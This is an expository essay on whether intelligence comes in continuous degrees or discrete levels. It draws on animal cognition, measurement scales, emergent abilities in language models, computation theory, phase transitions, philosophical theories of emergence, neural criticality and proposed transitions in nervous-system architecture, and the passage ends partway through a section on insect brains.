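# Does intelligence come in degrees or in levels? Emergence, phase transitions and the possibility of a level above the human

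## What it means for intelligence to come in degrees or in levels

A jellyfish, a crow, a chimpanzee and a person differ greatly in what they can learn and do. On one view, these differences form a continuous range, and the gap between a chimpanzee and a person is large but of the same kind as the gap between one chimpanzee and a slightly cleverer one. On the other, minds fall into distinct levels, and no number of small improvements within one level is enough to reach the next. If there are levels below the human one, there may also be one above it.

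Charles Darwin gave the classic statement of the continuous view in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he wrote that the difference in mind between humans and the higher animals is "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He still thought the difference was large. In the same passage he imagines an ape admitting that it can break nuts with a stone, but that the thought of shaping a stone into a tool is "quite beyond his scope". He argued for continuity by pointing out that other animals have memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and some reason, sometimes in a well-developed form. He also argued that numberless gradations fill the interval between a lamprey and an ape, which he thought wider than the interval between an ape and a person. Stedman, Kostelecky and colleagues (2017), in *Animal Cognition*, trace the idea to Enlightenment attacks on Descartes, who had made the mind a separate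 substance. Some psychologists now reject the continuous view, mainly on evidence about how animals handle sequences and relations.

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early form of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but above a threshold, the critical size, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds are sub-critical, meaning that an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a fairly small proportion are super-critical, so that one idea may lead to a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him very definitely sub-critical.

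To put the analogy in numbers, suppose each idea prompts r further ideas on average. One idea from outside then yields 1 + r + r² + … ideas in all, which equals 1/(1 − r) when r is below 1. The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 100 when r is 0.99, but at 1 the sum has no limit. So r can rise gradually while the outcome changes in kind at one point, as water does when it boils. Turing offered no evidence that minds work like this, and he described the analogy as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief". He also placed the threshold between some humans and others, rather than between humans and everything else.

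### A definition without an agreed scale

A working definition of intelligence has to cover crows, children and computer programs. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what dozens of existing definitions had in common and concluded that "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They left out learning and understanding because an agent needs both to succeed across many environments. They conceded that no definition is objectively correct. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still examines theirs as a candidate.

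The definition does not by itself give a way to measure intelligence, because somebody has to decide which goals and environments count and how much each one counts. Comparisons between animals show why this is difficult. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues, 2020) collects cases of species that excel at one task and do poorly at another. New Caledonian crows make tools to a pattern, yet ravens and keas solve most string-pulling problems more fully. Orangutans are better than chimpanzees at holding back an impulse. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides food, can remember over 100 hiding places after several months, far more than the average person could. In a version of the Monty Hall problem, a guessing game in which the best strategy is always to switch to the other unopened door, pigeons learned to switch on nearly every trial, while people did not.

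One animal clearly ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every task. If each does better on some tasks, the ranking depends on how much weight each task gets, and biology does not determine that. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow concluded in 1987 that, without a definition that gives intelligence a quantitative scale, nobody can justifiably claim that species differ quantitatively in intelligence, or that they do not. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) quotes his remark with approval.

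Researchers continue to defend both degrees and levels. In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, and that humans differ from them because only humans have a device for language, as recounted in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021). Others have recently returned to ranking species in a single order. *In what sense are dogs special?* notes this revival but does not adopt the approach. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (Barton and Barrett, 2025) describes a general intelligence that varies continuously across the tree of life as the field's dominant assumption, and disputes it. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (Leadbeater and Thornton, 2025) rejects any ranking that puts primates at the top and criticizes Darwin for measuring other minds by their likeness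 to ours.

This is less damaging to the idea of levels than it first appears. A single example is enough to show that one kind of mind can learn something another never can, and this doesn't require a total score for either.

### Scores that give only an order

Even within one species and one test, a score usually carries less information than it seems to. Someone who scores 60 on a reasoning test did better than someone who scores 50, who did better than someone who scores 40. But the two gaps may not reflect equal differences in reasoning ability, because the marks depend on how many easy and hard questions the examiner happened to include. Statisticians call such a scale ordinal because it gives only an order, so any rescaling that keeps the order is equally valid.

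Suppose five animals with steadily larger brains score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a test. An examiner who weights the harder items differently could give the same animals 10, 12, 14, 48 and 50. The animals rank in the same order, but their scores now jump between the third and the fourth instead of rising in equal steps. Rescoring can also turn a jump into a steady rise. Changing the scale of the horizontal axis can change the shape of the curve too. A curve that rises gently against brain mass in grams can look steep against the logarithm of brain mass, because the logarithm squeezes large values together.

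A gap in the scores is a true break if no value of the cause, however finely a researcher varies it, produces a score in the middle. No continuous stretching of the scale will fill such a gap. But with only a dozen species, or four sizes of computer model, a researcher can't tell a true break from a steep slope.

### Three senses of a level

People who say that a mind has reached a new level may mean quite different things by it.

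They may mean a *jump in performance*, a sharp rise in a measured score when its cause changes only slightly. For example, a learner driver who makes slightly fewer mistakes every week can still go from failing the test in March and April to passing it in May.

They may mean a *change of mechanism*, in which the learner starts solving the problem by a different internal procedure. For example, a child adds 6 and 7 by counting on her fingers, and a year later she remembers that the answer is 13.

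Or they may mean a *change of reach*, in which some things become learnable that no amount of time or training could have taught before. Someone born with only two of the usual three kinds of colour receptor cannot learn to tell certain reds from certain greens by eye. A third kind of receptor would make that whole range of distinctions learnable. This is the strongest sense, and the word *level* is best kept for it. A level is then a range of minds separated from those below by a change of reach.

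Any of these can happen without the others. The driver got a new licence without starting to drive in a new way. The child changed her method for 6 + 7, but her accuracy was perfect before and after. Even a change of reach can leave test results unchanged if nothing on the test depends on it, as when a person with a third colour receptor takes a test printed in black and white.

Experiments with animals show how easily different mechanisms can produce the same score. In a matching task, an animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and then has to choose the circle over a vertical line. Colombo and Scarf list three ways to succeed. The animal can memorise each whole arrangement of shapes along with the side to peck, learn a separate rule for each shape ("if circle, then circle"), or learn the general idea of choosing whatever matches. All three can give the same score on the training shapes.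 The experimenter can tell them apart only by introducing something unfamiliar, such as red and green patches, where memorised arrangements are useless but the general idea still works.

Turing made a similar point about machines. He wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that was given one sixteen-figure number and replied with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

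### A task of twenty steps

Long multiplication shows how steady improvement alone can produce a jump in performance. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand takes roughly 20 small operations, counting the single-digit products, the carries and the additions. Suppose a pupil gets each operation right with probability p, independently of the others, and never catches a mistake. The chance of a correct final answer is then p²⁰.

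| Success rate on each step | Chance of all 20 steps right | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | about 1% | about 3 steps |
| 0.90 | about 12% | about 7 steps |
| 0.95 | about 36% | about 14 steps |
| 0.98 | about 67% | about 34 steps |

Suppose a pupil's accuracy on each step of a 20-step multiplication rises from 80% to 98%. A teacher who marks each step sees that rise, while one who marks only final answers sees a pupil who was hardly ever right become one who usually is. The pupil has no new method and can learn nothing that was out of reach before. If p is the chance of getting a step right, the chance of getting all 20 right is p²⁰. The jump disappears on a logarithmic scale because the logarithm of p²⁰ is 20 times the logarithm of p. It can still matter a great deal in practice, since someone who needs the right product has little use for a pupil who gets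 only most of the steps right.

The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025): the number of steps a system completes with probability s is about ln(s)/ln(p). Their paper, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derives the formula for language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, and tests its assumptions. The researchers gave each model a list of words, each with a number attached, then named words one after another and asked the model to keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of those that had to answer without working anything out first fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns. Accuracy per step also declined as the task went on, partly because models became more likely to make errors after making earlier ones. p²⁰ is therefore a rough estimate, and real systems can do worse than it predicts.

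They can also do much better if the procedure changes. DeepSeek-V3, which answered at once, could not manage four steps, whereas R1, the version that writes out its reasoning first, managed over 100. Someone who saw only a steep curve of final scores could not tell that improvement from the pupil's.

A sudden gain in ability may depend on how the ability is measured, so each case needs to be checked by measuring the same behaviour in another way. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, did this for arithmetic in language models of increasing size. The gains looked abrupt when only fully correct answers counted, but smooth when the measure was how many pieces of the answer were wrong. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the second measure has faults too, since a model that gives 2724 for 4237 + 5487 gets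 only one piece wrong but is off by 7,000. Some jumps also remain under a continuous measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored multiple-choice exams by the probability that a model gave to the right option, and found the same tipping point as before.

### Fixed memory and unlimited memory

The clearest known discrete difference between two kinds of information processor comes from the theory of computation. A machine might be given the task of reading a row of brackets from left to right and deciding whether they match, meaning that every opening bracket has its own closing bracket. The row (()()) matches and (()( does not.

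If the machine has a fixed, finite memory, it can be in only so many internal states, say 100. Suppose it reads a row of one opening bracket, then starts again with a row of two, and so on up to 101. Because there are more rows than states, at least two of the rows must leave the machine in the same state. Say these are the rows with 5 and 8 opening brackets. If 5 closing brackets follow each, the first row matches and the second does not. But the machine was in the same state both times and has read the same symbols since, so it must give the same answer for both rows, and that answer is wrong for one of them. Training cannot help, because the argument holds whatever rules the machine has learned.

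A machine whose memory can grow without limit can check whether a row of brackets matches by using a short rule. It adds one for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket. If the count ever drops below zero, the row does not match, and if it ends at exactly zero, the row matches. The rule works at any depth of nesting. With several kinds of bracket, a count is not enough, and the machine has to keep a list of the brackets still open, with the latest on top.

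This is a change of reach in the full sense, but applying the idea to minds takes some care. Each extra cell of memory lets a finite machine handle somewhat deeper nesting, so strictly speaking it makes a tiny change of reach. Many such changes add up to a difference of degree, but no finite number of added cells gives a machine unlimited memory.

No brain or computer has unlimited memory. Twenty binary digits are enough to count past a million, so a modest finite machine that counts would pass any bracket test short enough for a person to write out. Unlike a machine that has memorised particular rows of brackets, it uses a rule that would handle deeper nesting if it had more storage. People, too, often have a rule but too little memory to apply it to harder cases. Someone who loses track of brackets nested 12 deep in their head can keep track by using the same rule with pencil and paper.

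### What to ask of each case

Claims about levels come from very different fields, among them the study of nervous systems, brain size, children, culture and artificial networks. The same questions apply to all of them:

- What did the researchers vary, or what varied in nature: the number of neurons, age, years of schooling, the quantity of training data?
- What did they measure, and does the score have a meaningful unit or only an order?
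- Does the jump survive a change of measure?
- Did the mechanism change, or the reach, or neither?

Reach is the hardest to establish, because it concerns what a mind could not learn under any training, and an experiment can try only some kinds. In the matching task, for example, pigeons failed for years to apply the idea of matching to new stimuli, while chimpanzees and monkeys did so readily. Then, as Colombo and Scarf report, experimenters made the birds peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, and trained them with three stimuli instead of the two used in earlier studies. The pigeons' results became indistinguishable from the monkeys'. The earlier failures were due to a feature of the test rather than a limit of the pigeon mind, and Macphail pointed out that nobody has a finite list of such features to rule out. Repeated failure alone is therefore weak evidence of a limit.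 It is much stronger evidence when someone can show from how the system works why it must fail, as with the brackets.

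## Magnets and random networks: how emergence and phase transitions work

In a few physical systems, we can calculate from the behaviour of the parts exactly when a gradual change in one condition will reorganise the whole. Physicists call this reorganisation a *phase transition*. People who think minds come in levels often borrow the term, so this section explains what it means for a magnet, a pan of water and a random network, where the mathematics is settled.

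### A cooling magnet

Iron stops being magnetic above about 770 °C. Each atom is still a tiny magnet, but the atoms point in all directions and cancel each other out. When the iron cools below that temperature, neighbouring atoms line up again.

Physicists study this with a simplified version, the Ising model, which is a large grid of arrows, each pointing up or down. Two neighbouring arrows have less energy when they agree, while heat flips arrows at random. The *control parameter* is the condition an experimenter varies, here the temperature T. The *order parameter* is the quantity that shows which phase the system is in. Here it is the magnetisation m, the average of all the arrows when up counts as +1 and down as −1.

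A rough calculation treats each arrow as responding only to the average of the others. The magnetisation then has to satisfy

m = tanh(m × Tc/T)

where Tc is the critical temperature and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero. The left side is the average that each arrow responds to, and the right side is the average that those responses produce, so the two must agree. They always agree at m = 0. Above Tc, the curve on the right starts out less steep than the straight line on the left and never meets it again, so zero is the only solution. Below Tc the curve starts out steeper and then bends over, which gives two more solutions, one positive and one negative. Zero is now unstable, because a slight excess of up arrows turns more of their neighbours up and the excess grows.

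Lars Onsager solved the model exactly for a flat grid in 1944, and an exact formula for its magnetisation followed within a few years. McKenzie (2025) recounts in *Emergence* that, until then, many scientists doubted that arrows influencing only their neighbours could produce order across a whole magnet.

| Temperature as a share of Tc | Magnetisation, rough calculation | Magnetisation, exact for a flat grid |
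|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

In the exact solution, magnetisation rises continuously from zero to half its full value within a thousandth of the critical temperature (Tc). An experimenter who took readings at intervals of 1% of Tc would see 0 followed by 0.69 and might well report a jump.

The arrangement of the arrows changes too. The rule that governs them treats up and down alike, and above Tc equal numbers point each way. Below Tc most of them point the same way, either up or down at random. Physicists call this *broken symmetry*, because the arrangement no longer has the symmetry of the rule.

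The fluctuations also change near the transition. Far above Tc, the direction of one arrow is related only to the directions of arrows close by. Nearer to Tc, patches of arrows pointing the same way grow larger and last longer, and at Tc they come in every size. A very weak outside magnet then has a large effect, and the grid takes a long time to settle after a disturbance.

The transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinite grid. McKenzie points out that with any finite number of arrows, every property of the system varies smoothly with temperature, although for a lump of iron the difference is far too small to measure. Whether a transition happens also depends on how the arrows are connected. Arrows in a single line never become ordered above absolute zero, however many there are. A boundary between a run of up arrows and a run of down arrows takes the same energy to create wherever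 it falls, and a long line has so many places for one that some always form. The line and the grid consist of the same parts with the same influence on their neighbours, so the number of parts alone does not determine whether a transition will happen.

### Boiling water

At sea level, water boils at 100 °C and its density falls by a factor of about 1,600. A boiling pan contains liquid and steam but nothing of a density halfway between, so measurements taken at many points in the pan would cluster at two values, a pattern known as *bimodality*. Turning the liquid into steam takes about five times as much heat as warming it from freezing to boiling, and the temperature stays at 100 °C while the water boils.

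Boiling also shows *hysteresis*, meaning the system switches at one point when the condition rises and at another when it falls. Clean water in a smooth cup can get well past 100 °C without boiling, because a bubble has to reach a certain size before it can grow. Steam can cool somewhat below 100 °C before droplets form. Between those two points, water at the same temperature may be liquid or steam, depending on which it was before. A magnet cooling through Tc with no outside field does neither of these things.

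McKenzie uses boiling water to show that an abrupt change need not produce a new kind of thing. Above about 374 °C and 218 times atmospheric pressure, liquid and gas are no longer distinct. Someone can therefore compress cold water beyond that pressure, heat it beyond that temperature, let the pressure drop and then cool it, and get ordinary steam without the water ever boiling. Every property changes gradually along this route, so liquid and gas differ only in degree, even though the usual route between them crosses a 1,600-fold jump. Conversely, McKenzie lists glasses among the materials that take on new properties through a smooth change, with no jump.

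A wide gap between the minds of two living species therefore does not establish a difference in kind, since a gradual series of extinct species may connect them. Such a series could still include a difference in kind.

### A random network

A threshold is easiest to derive in a random network. Such a network starts as a large number of points, called nodes, and random pairs of them are joined until each node has c links on average. Around 1960, Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi worked out what happens as c increases.

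Let S be the share of nodes that belong to the largest cluster, meaning the largest group in which every node can reach every other along some chain of links. Consider one node and the N others it might link to. It links to each with probability c/N, and a share S of them belong to the largest cluster. So each of the others has a chance of cS/N of connecting the node to that cluster. The chance that none of them does is (1 − cS/N)ᴺ, which for large N is very close to exp(−cS). But the chance that a node lies outside the largest cluster is also 1 − S. Setting the two equal gives

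S = 1 − exp(−cS).

S = 0 always solves this equation. When S is small, the right side is roughly cS, so it exceeds the left side only if c is greater than 1. In that case the two sides meet again at a positive value of S. Up to c = 1, even the largest cluster contains a negligible share of the nodes. Its share is about 0.18 at c = 1.1, 0.58 at 1.5 and 0.80 at 2. Each node keeps gaining links at the same rate as c passes 1. But a message that passes along every link would reach only a handful of nodes at c = 0.9, and at c = 1.5 it could reach more than half the network.

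The threshold is 1 for the same reason as in Turing's comparison of a mind to an atomic pile. Each node reached leads to about c more, so below the threshold the average cluster has 1/(1 − c) nodes.

The transition is less sharp in a finite network. At c = 1 the largest cluster has roughly N^(2/3) nodes, which is about 100 in a network of 1,000 (10%) and about 10,000 in a network of a million (1%). The range of c over which the transition is blurred shrinks at the same rate, from about 0.1 either side of c = 1 to about 0.01. Someone who studied only the smaller network would see the largest cluster grow gradually and could easily miss the threshold.

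### Telling a transition from a steep curve

These examples suggest what to look for when a measured curve rises sharply:

- The rise gets steeper in larger systems and settles at a fixed value of the control parameter.
- Near a continuous transition like the magnet's, fluctuations grow and the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances.
- Near an abrupt transition like boiling, cases cluster at two values and the system shows hysteresis.
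- Several independent measures of how the system is organised change at the same point.
- There is an order parameter that describes the organisation itself, as magnetisation does, rather than a score on a test.

Any one of these can mislead. Pooled test scores from five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds will cluster around two values even if every child improves gradually. Hysteresis is harder to produce by accident, so some psychologists have looked for it in children's development, using what they call catastrophe models.

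The pupil doing a 20-step multiplication fails these tests. To get half of her final answers right, she needs to get each step right about 96.6% of the time, or about 99.65% of the time if there are 200 steps. The steep part of the curve keeps moving towards 100% as the task gets longer, rather than settling at a fixed accuracy. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, whereas in the magnet and the network the transition comes from the parts affecting one another.

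### What emergence means

McKenzie defines an emergent property as one that the whole has and its parts do not. Magnetic phases and largest clusters fit this definition, because a single iron atom cannot be in an ordered or a disordered phase and a single network node has no largest cluster. Emergence is very common by this definition, and the main disagreement is over how the properties of the whole depend on the parts.

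In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), the philosopher C. D. Broad argued that nobody could deduce some properties of a whole, even in theory, from complete knowledge of its parts as they behave separately or in other combinations. He gave silver chloride as an example, because he thought nothing about silver or chlorine alone would reveal its properties. Within a few years physicists were using quantum mechanics to calculate how atoms bond, and chemistry stopped being a good example. McKenzie describes a recent calculation that derives the triangular shape of a molecule of three deuterium atoms from quantum theory, without assuming that it has a shape. Broad also argued that a perfect mathematician could work out the structure of ammonia but not what it smells like to us, and this example has lasted better.

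The physicist Philip Anderson defended a more modest view in his essay *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could work out the rest of science from them. Large collections of particles break symmetries, as the magnet does, and scientists need new concepts to describe the result. The history of physics supports him. McKenzie notes that theorists knew the laws governing electrons and nuclei, yet experimenters found most new states of matter, including superconductivity, before anyone had predicted them. Theorists predicted the few exceptions from simplified models rather than from a full description of a particular material.

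Mark Bedau gave a more exact version in 1997. He called a property *weakly emergent* if it follows from the parts and their rules but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Its rules fit in a few lines, but in general the only way to find out whether a given pattern will grow for ever is to run it.

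David Chalmers distinguished weak emergence from *strong emergence* in a 2006 essay. He used *weak* more loosely, for properties that are unexpected given the rules but still follow from them. A strongly emergent property could not be deduced from facts about the parts, even in principle. Chalmers thought conscious experience was the one clear case, a view close to what Broad said about the smell of ammonia.

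The magnet and the network are not strongly emergent, since a few lines of algebra are enough to find their thresholds. A level of intelligence would not have to be strongly emergent either. A machine with fixed memory can check nested brackets only up to a certain depth. Removing that limit completely changes what the machine can do, yet the limit follows entirely from how the machine works.

### Whether higher-level causes are redundant

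Jaegwon Kim raised a problem for the view that emergent properties have effects. Suppose a woman's thirst makes her reach for a glass. Her thirst depends on a state of her neurons, and that state is already enough to move her arm. It then seems that either the thirst is the same thing as the state of her neurons, or the movement has two complete causes, or the thirst does not help cause the movement.

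Some philosophers accept that thirst just is a state of the neurons. Ned Block and others replied that Kim's argument proves too much. Neurons consist of molecules and molecules of atoms, so by the same reasoning neurons would do nothing either, and only the lowest level of physics, if there is one, would cause anything. Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be no more specific than its effect requires. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet card, the card's being red explains the peck better than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson card too.

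Hoel (2025) makes a similar point in *Causal Emergence 2.0* about a thermostat that reads 20 °C. The room's temperature was necessary for that reading. The exact positions and speeds of the air molecules were sufficient to produce it but not necessary, because countless other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

Another version of the objection concerns information. A summary of a system never contains more information than the full description, so a higher-level description can seem to add only convenience. *Emergence as the conversion of information* calls this the null hypothesis of reductionism.

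In *When the map is better than the territory*, Hoel (2016) argues that a coarse description of a system can be better than a complete one. *Coarse-graining* replaces many detailed states with a few broader ones. To compare the two descriptions, Hoel imagines an experimenter who puts the system into each of its states equally often and sees which state comes next. His measure, *effective information*, is the number of bits that the starting state gives about the next one.

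Hoel's simplest example is a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves at random to one of those seven, and from the eighth it stays where it is. Knowing that the system starts in the eighth state identifies the next state out of eight possibilities, which gives 3 bits of information. Knowing that it starts in one of the others rules out only the eighth, which gives about 0.19 bits. The average over all eight starting states is about 0.54 bits. If the first seven states are grouped as A and the eighth is called B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B, so the starting state gives 1 bit when A and B are equally frequent. Hoel calls this gain *causal emergence*.

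In a 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that the gain is "a normalization issue". If the eight detailed states are equally frequent, A occurs seven times as often as B. With those frequencies, the coarse description also gives 0.54 bits, so there is no gain. Aaronson added that anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the coarse one, and so can always predict at least as well.

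Hoel replies that he is measuring what each state would do if someone brought it about, which should not depend on how often the state occurs in nature. A randomised trial similarly ignores which patients would normally have taken the drug. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) also tried more than a dozen other measures of causal strength from several fields, and found cases of causal emergence with every one.

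Hoel's newer theory replaces effective information with sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity is high when the effect would be unlikely without the cause. In the eight-state example, each of the first seven states has a sufficiency of 1/7 for the state that follows it, while A has a sufficiency of 1 for A. Neither figure depends on how often the states occur, so the theory avoids Aaronson's arithmetic. But predicting "somewhere in A" is much easier than predicting one exact state, so a reductionist can still attribute the gain to asking a less detailed question.

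Hoel's original measure can also reward grouping together states that behave differently. In a second eight-state example, the first seven states have quite different probabilities of leading to each next state, yet treating them as one still gives the highest score. Doctors had the same problem with total cholesterol. Two kinds of cholesterol affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind goes up. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) notes a later correction that also requires the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy.

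McKenzie reports that biologists have studied protein networks in more than 1,800 species and generally found stronger causal emergence in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. But the calculations become very hard for large systems such as brains, so researchers cannot yet use the measure to determine whether one animal's mind works at a higher level than another's.

### Emergence without a jump

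In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) offer a test for emergence that does not require a single number. They say a system shows emergence when its parts become organised in a way that allows a new, simpler description that still predicts what the system will do. For example, an engineer can predict the flow of water through a pipe from the water's pressure and density without following any molecules. They also say that emergence has "no requirement for discontinuity", so the change need not be sudden.

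They list five conditions and think that the word typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- *Scaling*: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- *Criticality*: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and needs a new description afterwards.
- *Compression*: the system itself uses a compressed representation to work more accurately or efficiently.
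- *Novel bases*: the system finds a small set of building blocks from which it can put together the regularities it meets.
- *Generalization*: abilities that come from one task help with different ones.

Since criticality is only one of the five, a system can show emergence without any sharp change. A sharp change also does not by itself imply emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that works only once its last loop is in place. Its performance goes from nothing to complete in one step, but only because someone finished writing the code.

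Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of system. In a *knowledge-out* system, complex behaviour comes from large numbers of nearly identical parts that follow simple rules. A quartz crystal, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed its atoms to do that. A *knowledge-in* system, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, takes in a lot of structure from its surroundings, and evolution or learning adjusts its parts one by one. Emergence is harder to establish in a knowledge-in system because selection or training may have put a new ability there directly. Researchers therefore have to find the simpler organisation inside the system as well as show good performance. Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence on language models still incomplete by this standard.

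The five conditions are less strict than they look. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that meeting one can be enough, and compression and novel bases overlap a good deal. The most important requirement is a simpler description that still predicts the system's behavior, which they treat as a minimum.

They apply the same idea to intelligence, which they distinguish from having many abilities. A calculator is very capable, but it cannot notice that two of its procedures are alike and adapt one to a new purpose. A physicist can use the inverse square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. In their view, intelligence means solving a wide range of problems efficiently by reusing a few compact ideas. Legg and Hutter instead define intelligence by an agent's success across many environments, regardless of how the agent achieves it.

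In one of Krakauer and colleagues' examples, different mechanisms lead to the same result. Monkeys and people can both learn two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols by trial and error. As they learn, neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, come to represent which set is in use. A person, unlike a monkey, can also reach this arrangement within minutes of hearing an explanation. Krakauer and colleagues take this as evidence that understanding a sentence can reorganise a network of neurons, which is the kind of higher-level cause that Kim thought redundant. Kim could answer that hearing and understanding the sentence are themselves events in neurons.

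### Brains near a critical point

Some neuroscientists think that brains keep themselves close to a phase transition. John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz started most of this work with *Neuronal Avalanches in Neocortical Circuits* (2003). They placed slices of rat cortex on a grid of 60 electrodes and recorded spontaneous bursts of activity spreading between electrodes. On average, each active electrode led to activity at about one more. The number of bursts of size s fell roughly as s^(−3/2), so a burst ten times as large was about 32 times as rare.

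A branching process at its threshold produces the same pattern. McKenzie describes the mathematics for sand piles, epidemics, bankruptcies and brains. R is the average number of further events each event causes. As with clusters in the random network, when R is below 1 an average burst contains 1/(1 − R) events, and very large bursts are extremely rare. At R = 1, burst sizes follow the −3/2 rule.

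A brain could benefit from staying near this point. A signal dies out before it gets far if R is well below 1, while even a faint signal sets off activity everywhere, somewhat as in a seizure, if R is well above 1. In models, a network close to the threshold can distinguish the widest range of signal strengths.

The burst sizes are weak evidence by themselves. Jonathan Touboul and Alain Destexhe showed in 2017 that model networks with no critical point nearby can give very similar statistics. In 2018, Jens Wilting and Viola Priesemann estimated R from recordings of rats, cats and monkeys, using a method that allows for the many neurons electrodes miss. They got about 0.98, just below the threshold, which makes the average burst about 50 events long. Keith Hengen and Woodrow Shew are more favourable to criticality in their 2025 review, *Is Criticality a Unified Setpoint of Brain Function?*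 They analysed 140 datasets published since 2003 and concluded that much of the disagreement comes from the choice of method rather than from the brains.

But even if Hengen and Shew are right, their result does not show that minds come in levels. Researchers have reported such bursts in zebrafish larvae, turtles, rats, monkeys and people. If all of these brains stay near the same threshold, being near it cannot distinguish a person from a fish. For a phase transition to separate two species, some condition would have to put them on opposite sides of a critical value, and an order parameter would have to differ between them.

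The number of neurons may not be that condition, even though it is the obvious candidate. Adding arrows to the magnet's grid makes its transition sharper, but only a change in temperature or in the strength of the coupling pushes the grid through it. In the random network, the threshold depends on the number of links per node, so adding nodes while c stays at 0.9 never produces a giant cluster. A larger brain might cross a threshold if its growth also changed how its neurons connect.

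## Nervous systems from jellyfish to humans: proposed transitions in architecture

Some biologists and philosophers think that animal minds evolved in stages, brought about more by new ways of connecting neurons than by extra neurons. They borrow the idea of a *major transition* from evolutionary biology.

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry made the idea famous in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They listed eight transitions, including the joining of separate genes into chromosomes, the move from single cells to many-celled bodies, and the appearance of human societies with language. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, says they used two criteria. In some transitions, things that once reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, as the cells of an animal do. In others, living things gained a new way to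 store and pass on information. Critics object that a transition often meets one criterion but not the other. Language, for example, is a new way to pass on information, but it does not turn its speakers into a single organism.

A major transition matters because it changes what can evolve next. Chromosomes may have evolved because a cell copies all the genes on a chromosome together, which reduces conflict between them. They only later allowed networks of genes to arise that could build complicated bodies. A transition may be slow and have little effect at first. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) write in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* that major transitions "do not need to be sudden, or inevitable, or dramatic".

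A major transition in this sense changes what an animal's descendants can become over many generations. It need not change the animal's own reach, meaning what it can learn with enough training, so an animal born just after a transition might learn exactly what its parents learned. The transition leads to a new level of intelligence only if the descendants evolve minds that can learn things the old wiring could never support.

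### Five architectures

Barron and colleagues look for transitions in the *computational architecture* of nervous systems. By this they mean the basic operations, representations and memory available to an animal, and above all its *control flow*, the path information takes from the senses to the muscles. They describe five architectures.

A hydra, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish, has a *decentralised* nervous system, with neurons spread through its body and no brain. Its senses act mainly on nearby parts. The neurons form three separate networks. One makes the body narrower, another pulls it into a ball and the third stretches it in response to light. Nerve nets carry signals faster and more precisely than chemicals drifting from cell to cell, so a larger body can move as a unit. They also support simple learning. Hydras and jellyfish can get used to a harmless stimulus or become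 more sensitive after a strong one, and sea anemones can learn to associate one stimulus with another. But a net needs many connections to bring many senses together. Linking each of 100 points directly to every other takes 4,950 connections, while linking each to a single hub takes 100.

A flatworm has such a hub. Clusters of neurons in its head receive signals from the main sense organs and send commands to the body along nerve cords. Information in this *centralised* architecture flows mostly one way. Worms with this kind of nervous system can combine different senses, generalise from one stimulus to similar ones, and learn that a signal matters in one setting but not in another. They are slower to learn that a stimulus predicts something if they have often met it before and nothing followed. The drawbacks of a hub are that it is a bottleneck and that damage to it can disable the whole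 animal.

In an insect's brain, information flows backwards as much as forwards, which makes the architecture *recurrent*. Activity can circulate after a stimulus has gone, so the insect can connect two events with a gap between them. It can also use a copy of its own movement commands to tell its own motion from motion in the world. Loops save tissue too, because a signal that passes through the same ten neurons five times can do a job that might otherwise need five layers of ten, although it takes longer. But recurrent networks are harder to train than centralised ones, which can work well from the start.

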